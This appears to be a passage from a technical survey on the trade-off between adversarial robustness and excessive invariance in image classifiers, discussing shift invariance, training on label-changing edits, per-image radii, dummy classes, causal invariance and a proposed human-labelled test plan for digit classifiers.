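Requiring invariance to shifts causes a similar conflict. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) explain it in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* with two images, a white dot (+1) and a black dot (−1), each on a grey background (0). If the dots are in the same place, a linear classifier can use only that pixel, and an attacker has to erase the dot, a change of ℓ2 length 1. But if the classifier must give the same answer wherever the dot appears, the best linear classifier weights every pixel equally, so it can use only the total brightness.

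In a 784-pixel image, the white dot raises the total by 1. An attacker can cancel this by darkening every pixel by 1/784, which nobody would notice. The ℓ2 length of the change is

$$\sqrt{784}\times\frac{1}{784}=\frac{1}{28}\approx 0.036.$$

Shift invariance makes the classifier 28 times easier to fool, and the problem is worse with larger images. Singla and colleagues proved that certain infinitely wide shift-invariant networks learn the same linear boundary, and real trained networks behaved similarly.

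Yet the two requirements are compatible in this example. A white-dot image and a black-dot image are at least √2 apart, wherever the dots are. A classifier that picks the class of the nearest such image ignores shifts and resists any change smaller than about 0.71. The networks fail because they learn to classify by total brightness.

Singla and colleagues tested the effect on real digits by varying only the padding around MNIST images, which controls how much a network ignores shifts. The share of images that kept their predicted label after a random shift rose from 18% without padding to 98% with the most padding, and robustness fell. They also found that AlexNet, which is less shift-invariant than newer image networks, lost accuracy more slowly as attacks grew stronger. That comparison is weaker evidence because the networks differ in many other ways.

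Shift invariance can lower or raise robustness, depending on the data. On one artificial dataset, fooling a shift-invariant network took an average change of 0.033, compared with 0.113 for a network without built-in shift invariance. On another dataset, made of regular waves, the shift-invariant network was harder to fool, at 0.272 compared with 0.129. A shifted wave is still a combination of the same two basic waves, so ignoring shifts adds little to what the network has to separate. Shifted copies of a random pattern spread through the whole input space and leave less room between the classes.

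Building an invariance into a network can protect it against attacks that use the same transformation. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that networks designed to handle rotations were much less vulnerable to geometric attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) adds that training on rotated images can never guarantee that a network ignores rotations, whereas a suitable design can. People can specify which changes are harmless when the changes are rotations, but they can't specify every change that turns a 3 into a 5.

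### Training on edits that change the label

Rotations and shifts can also reduce excessive invariance. Tramèr and colleagues built a task around an overly robust feature. Randomising that feature in the training data would force a network to use the feature that determines the true label. For real digits, they trained networks against an attacker that first rotates and shifts the image slightly, then changes its pixels within an ℓ∞ radius.

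The rotated and shifted images fill some of the gaps between MNIST digits. If a shifted 5 lies close to a 3, training at a large radius requires the network to give some images near both of them two labels at once. The network can't do this, so its robust accuracy falls. This drop is a useful sign that the radius may be too large.

Networks trained this way agreed with people more often on the successful label-changing edits of size 0.4, but at large radii they still agreed less often than an undefended network. Small rotations and shifts cover only some of the digits that people can recognise, so large gaps remain.

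A more direct remedy is to train on the edited digits themselves. Rauter and colleagues added to the training the 500 automated edits that ten people had relabelled. They tested the networks on handmade edits that were not in the training set:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Under ℓ∞ attack (0.3) | Agreement with people on edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
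| Adversarial, then edits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both at once recovered 13 of the 22 points of lost agreement but lowered accuracy under attack by 10 points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the altered images have a new true label. Rauter and colleagues calculated that the combined method gives the most correct answers if the share is between 43% and 90%. Adversarial training alone does better below that range, and ordinary training does better above it.

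When the edits carried the algorithm's labels instead of people's, the adversarially trained network fell to 17.4% accuracy under attack and 28.0% agreement. Adding a requirement with wrong labels did more damage than adding none.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because the experiment used only 500 training edits, one dataset and about 100 test images of each kind. Training was also unstable. After 923 steps, the combined network had reached 87% accuracy under attack and 76% agreement, both better than at the end of training, but choosing the best step afterwards exaggerates what the method can reliably do. Balanced Adversarial Training, which pairs synonyms with antonyms, gave comparable gains for text, so the idea isn't limited to digits.

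### A separate radius for each image

One can also change the requirement that causes the trouble instead of adding another. If a single radius is too large for some images and too small for others, each image could have its own. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019), the ideal radius for each image is the largest that includes no image of another class, which is just below ε\*(x), the length of the shortest label-changing edit.

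Nobody knows ε\*(x) for 50,000 photographs, so they estimate a radius from the network's own mistakes. Training starts with one radius for every image. After that, each time an image comes up, the method

1. attacks it at slightly more than its current radius, and raises the radius if the network still gives the right label,
2. otherwise attacks it at the current radius, and keeps that radius if the network resists, and
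3. otherwise lowers the radius.

Compared with ordinary adversarial training, this gave the following results (shared radius first, individual radii second):

| Dataset, network and attack | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255 | 83.2% → 87.3% | 42.4% → 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10, 8/255 | 86.9% → 91.3% | 44.8% → 46.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, 8/255 | 55.1% → 63.9% | 19.9% → 17.1% |
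| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 4/255 | 51.0% → 62.7% | 50.9% → 61.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 16/255 | 51.0% → 62.7% | 35.8% → 22.7% |

Standard accuracy rose by at least four points every time. On ImageNet, the method improved accuracy against small attacks but lowered it by 13 points against large ones, as one would expect if many images ended up with a small radius.

Balaji and colleagues argue that robustness at the usual radius is impossible because the balls around images of different classes overlap. They illustrate this with a photograph of a bird whose ball contains images of a deer. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) instead assumes that the radius is much smaller than the distance between classes, and cites the separations measured by Yang and colleagues. In a study of attacked photographs, Bartoldson and colleagues found label-changing perturbations at 8/255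 for at least 2.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images, which supports a position in between. Overlap occurs, but nobody has shown that it is common enough to explain a four-point gain.

Researchers also disagree about whether individual radii improve the trade-off or only move a network along it. Balaji and colleagues report better results than any single radius could give. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes larger and adaptive radii as attempts to shift the balance between clean and robust accuracy, much like the weight in TRADES, but its experiments varied only a shared radius and found marginal gains in robustness. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports that MMA, a related method with individual radii, failed to beat standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. Balaji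 and colleagues used up to 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

Using the network's mistakes in place of human labels is a serious flaw when the problem is excessive invariance. Suppose a small edit turns a 3 into a 5 but the network still answers "3". The method counts this as a successful defence and raises the radius, so it rewards excessive invariance. A small radius is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the image is close to another class or that the network is weak there. Human labels near each image would remove both problems, but collecting them for a whole training set would be very expensive.

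### An extra class for altered images

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, relax a different part of the requirement. Adversarial training requires a network to put an altered image of a cat in the same class as an ordinary one. Their method adds a second, "dummy" class for every original one, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of 10. The network may classify the altered image as "cat" or "altered cat", and a final step converts both to "cat".

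In training, each image's target splits its weight between the original class and its dummy. An ordinary photograph might have 0.9 on "cat" and 0.1 on "altered cat", and an attacked one the reverse. Wang and colleagues found that a strict division, with all the weight on one class, made the network overfit to the particular attack used in training.

Wang and colleagues added the extra classes because some images seem impossible to defend in the usual way. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with four methods, including adversarial training and TRADES, and attacked them. For over 80% of the test images, the four networks either all resisted the attack or all failed, and they always misclassified up to 40% of the attacked images. Wang and colleagues conclude that requiring the original and attacked versions of an image to share one class is too strict. They report that the extra classes improved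 both standard and robust accuracy for all four methods on three datasets.

The repeated failures have other possible explanations. Prach and Lampert's experiments suggest that robust learning needs far more data than CIFAR-10 contains. If so, four networks trained on the same 50,000 images would fail on many of the same test images. Some images are also hard for every method because they are ambiguous or unusual. The overlap shows that the failures don't depend much on the training method, but it can't show that the requirement itself causes them.

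An attack designed for ten classes could overstate the robustness of such a network, because it may stop once it has changed the output from "cat" to "altered cat", although the final answer is still "cat". A fair attack has to target the final answer and lower both outputs together.

The method assumes that the original label is still right after every change within the radius. If an edit turns a 3 into a 5, the network is still trained to classify the image as "altered 3", and the final answer is "3". The extra classes may therefore make a network more accurate without making it less invariant.

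### Requirements based on causes

In *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (May 2026), Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues argue that robustness, fairness, privacy and explainability each require a model's behaviour to stay the same under some set of changes, and that these requirements conflict when they cover too many changes. Their remedy, selective invariance, is to choose requirements so that a model ignores features that merely accompany the label and responds to those that cause it.

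The proposal requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The example is a simulated model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Laboratory results are a legitimate clinical signal, but insurance type is an unfair proxy for age, and some measurements reflect only how a particular hospital records its data. Hospitals also have different policies, which affect readmission, so ignoring everything about the hospital would discard useful information.

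They compared methods that apply one constraint everywhere with methods that use the graph:

- Adding noise to every feature for privacy reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still infer the insurance type.
- Making predictions independent of age also weakened the legitimate signal from the laboratory results.
- Removing the features that the graph ruled out gave the best fairness, privacy and explainability.
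- A method with only partial causal knowledge, trained on data from several hospitals, did best at a hospital it had not seen.

Binkyte and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept. They generated all the data from one model and gave the causal method the correct graph, so it was likely to do well.

They acknowledge several objections. A wrong causal graph leads to the wrong invariances, and observational data alone often can't determine the right one. Methods that learn causes indirectly need varied training data, because if every hospital shares a misleading pattern, the model may treat it as a cause. They cite work by Elan Rosenfeld and others in which a well-known method of this kind failed when there were too few training environments. Others consider causal methods impractical and expect larger models to solve the problem.

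For digits, the approach suits faults like the giveaway pixel in shiftMNIST, because anyone can declare that the pixel doesn't cause the label and then remove or randomise it. It is harder to apply to the difference between a 3 and a 5, which lies in how the strokes connect and not in any single pixel. A graph with a variable such as "the upper stroke opens to the right" would help only if a program could compute that variable from the pixels. For an arbitrary image, this is close to the original problem of recognising the digit.

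### A test plan for one digit classifier

None of these remedies removes the need to ask people what altered images show. Rauter and colleagues recommend that future work on defences also report performance on label-changing edits. Researchers could do this for a single classifier of digits with about 13,000 human labels, ten for each edited image.

The first step is to choose a radius. Editors take 300 test images and try as hard as they can to turn each into another digit at several ℓ∞ radii, such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Ten people then label every result, and an edit succeeds if at least seven agree on a new digit. Suppose no edit succeeds at 0.2 and a quarter succeed at 0.3. Zero successes in 300 attempts means the true rate for these editors is probably below 1%, so 0.2 is a reasonable choice. Better editors might still succeed at 0.2, just as handmade edits in the study by Tramèr and colleagues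 succeeded far more often than automated ones.

Next, the editors make two versions of each of another 200 images: one that people still read as the original digit and one that people read as a different digit. Researchers call such a group of similar inputs with known labels a contrast set. In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues had people do something similar for text, making as few changes as possible to reverse a document's meaning.

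The label-changing and harmless versions should use the same tools and changes of the same size, such as grey strokes at a radius of 0.4. If only the label-changing versions contained grey strokes, a network could pass by changing its answer whenever it detected grey. The harmless versions should include those that most disturb the classifier, as well as small rotations combined with pixel changes, since mixed attacks reduced accuracy so much in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments. None of the test edits should appear in the training data.

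The last comparison is with an ordinary network of the same architecture, trained on the same images. Without it, nobody can tell how much accuracy the robust training cost. The results might look like this (all figures are invented):

| Measure | Ordinary network | Trained at radius 0.4 | Trained at 0.2, with label-changing edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 99.3% | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.2 | 0% | 96% | 93% |
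| Harmless edits correct | 55% | 97% | 88% |
| Label-changing edits correct | 60% | 12% | 74% |
| Both edits in a pair correct | 30% | 11% | 66% |

The network trained at a radius of 0.4 has the best robust accuracy and would rank first in most published comparisons, but it gets 88% of the label-changing edits wrong. The ordinary network has the highest standard accuracy and handles those edits much better, but any competent attack defeats it. The third network doesn't have the best standard or robust accuracy, but it is the only one that usually gets both edits in a pair right.

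Scoring pairs is more informative than averaging accuracy on the two kinds of edit. The first two networks look almost equally good by their averages, 57.5% and 54.5%, but their pair scores are 30% and 11%. A program that always repeated the original label would average 50% and get no pairs right.

With 200 pairs, the margin of error on a score of 66% is about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish these three networks. The original comparison at a radius of 0.3 used only 21 edits, so the margin on a score of 33% is about 20 points.
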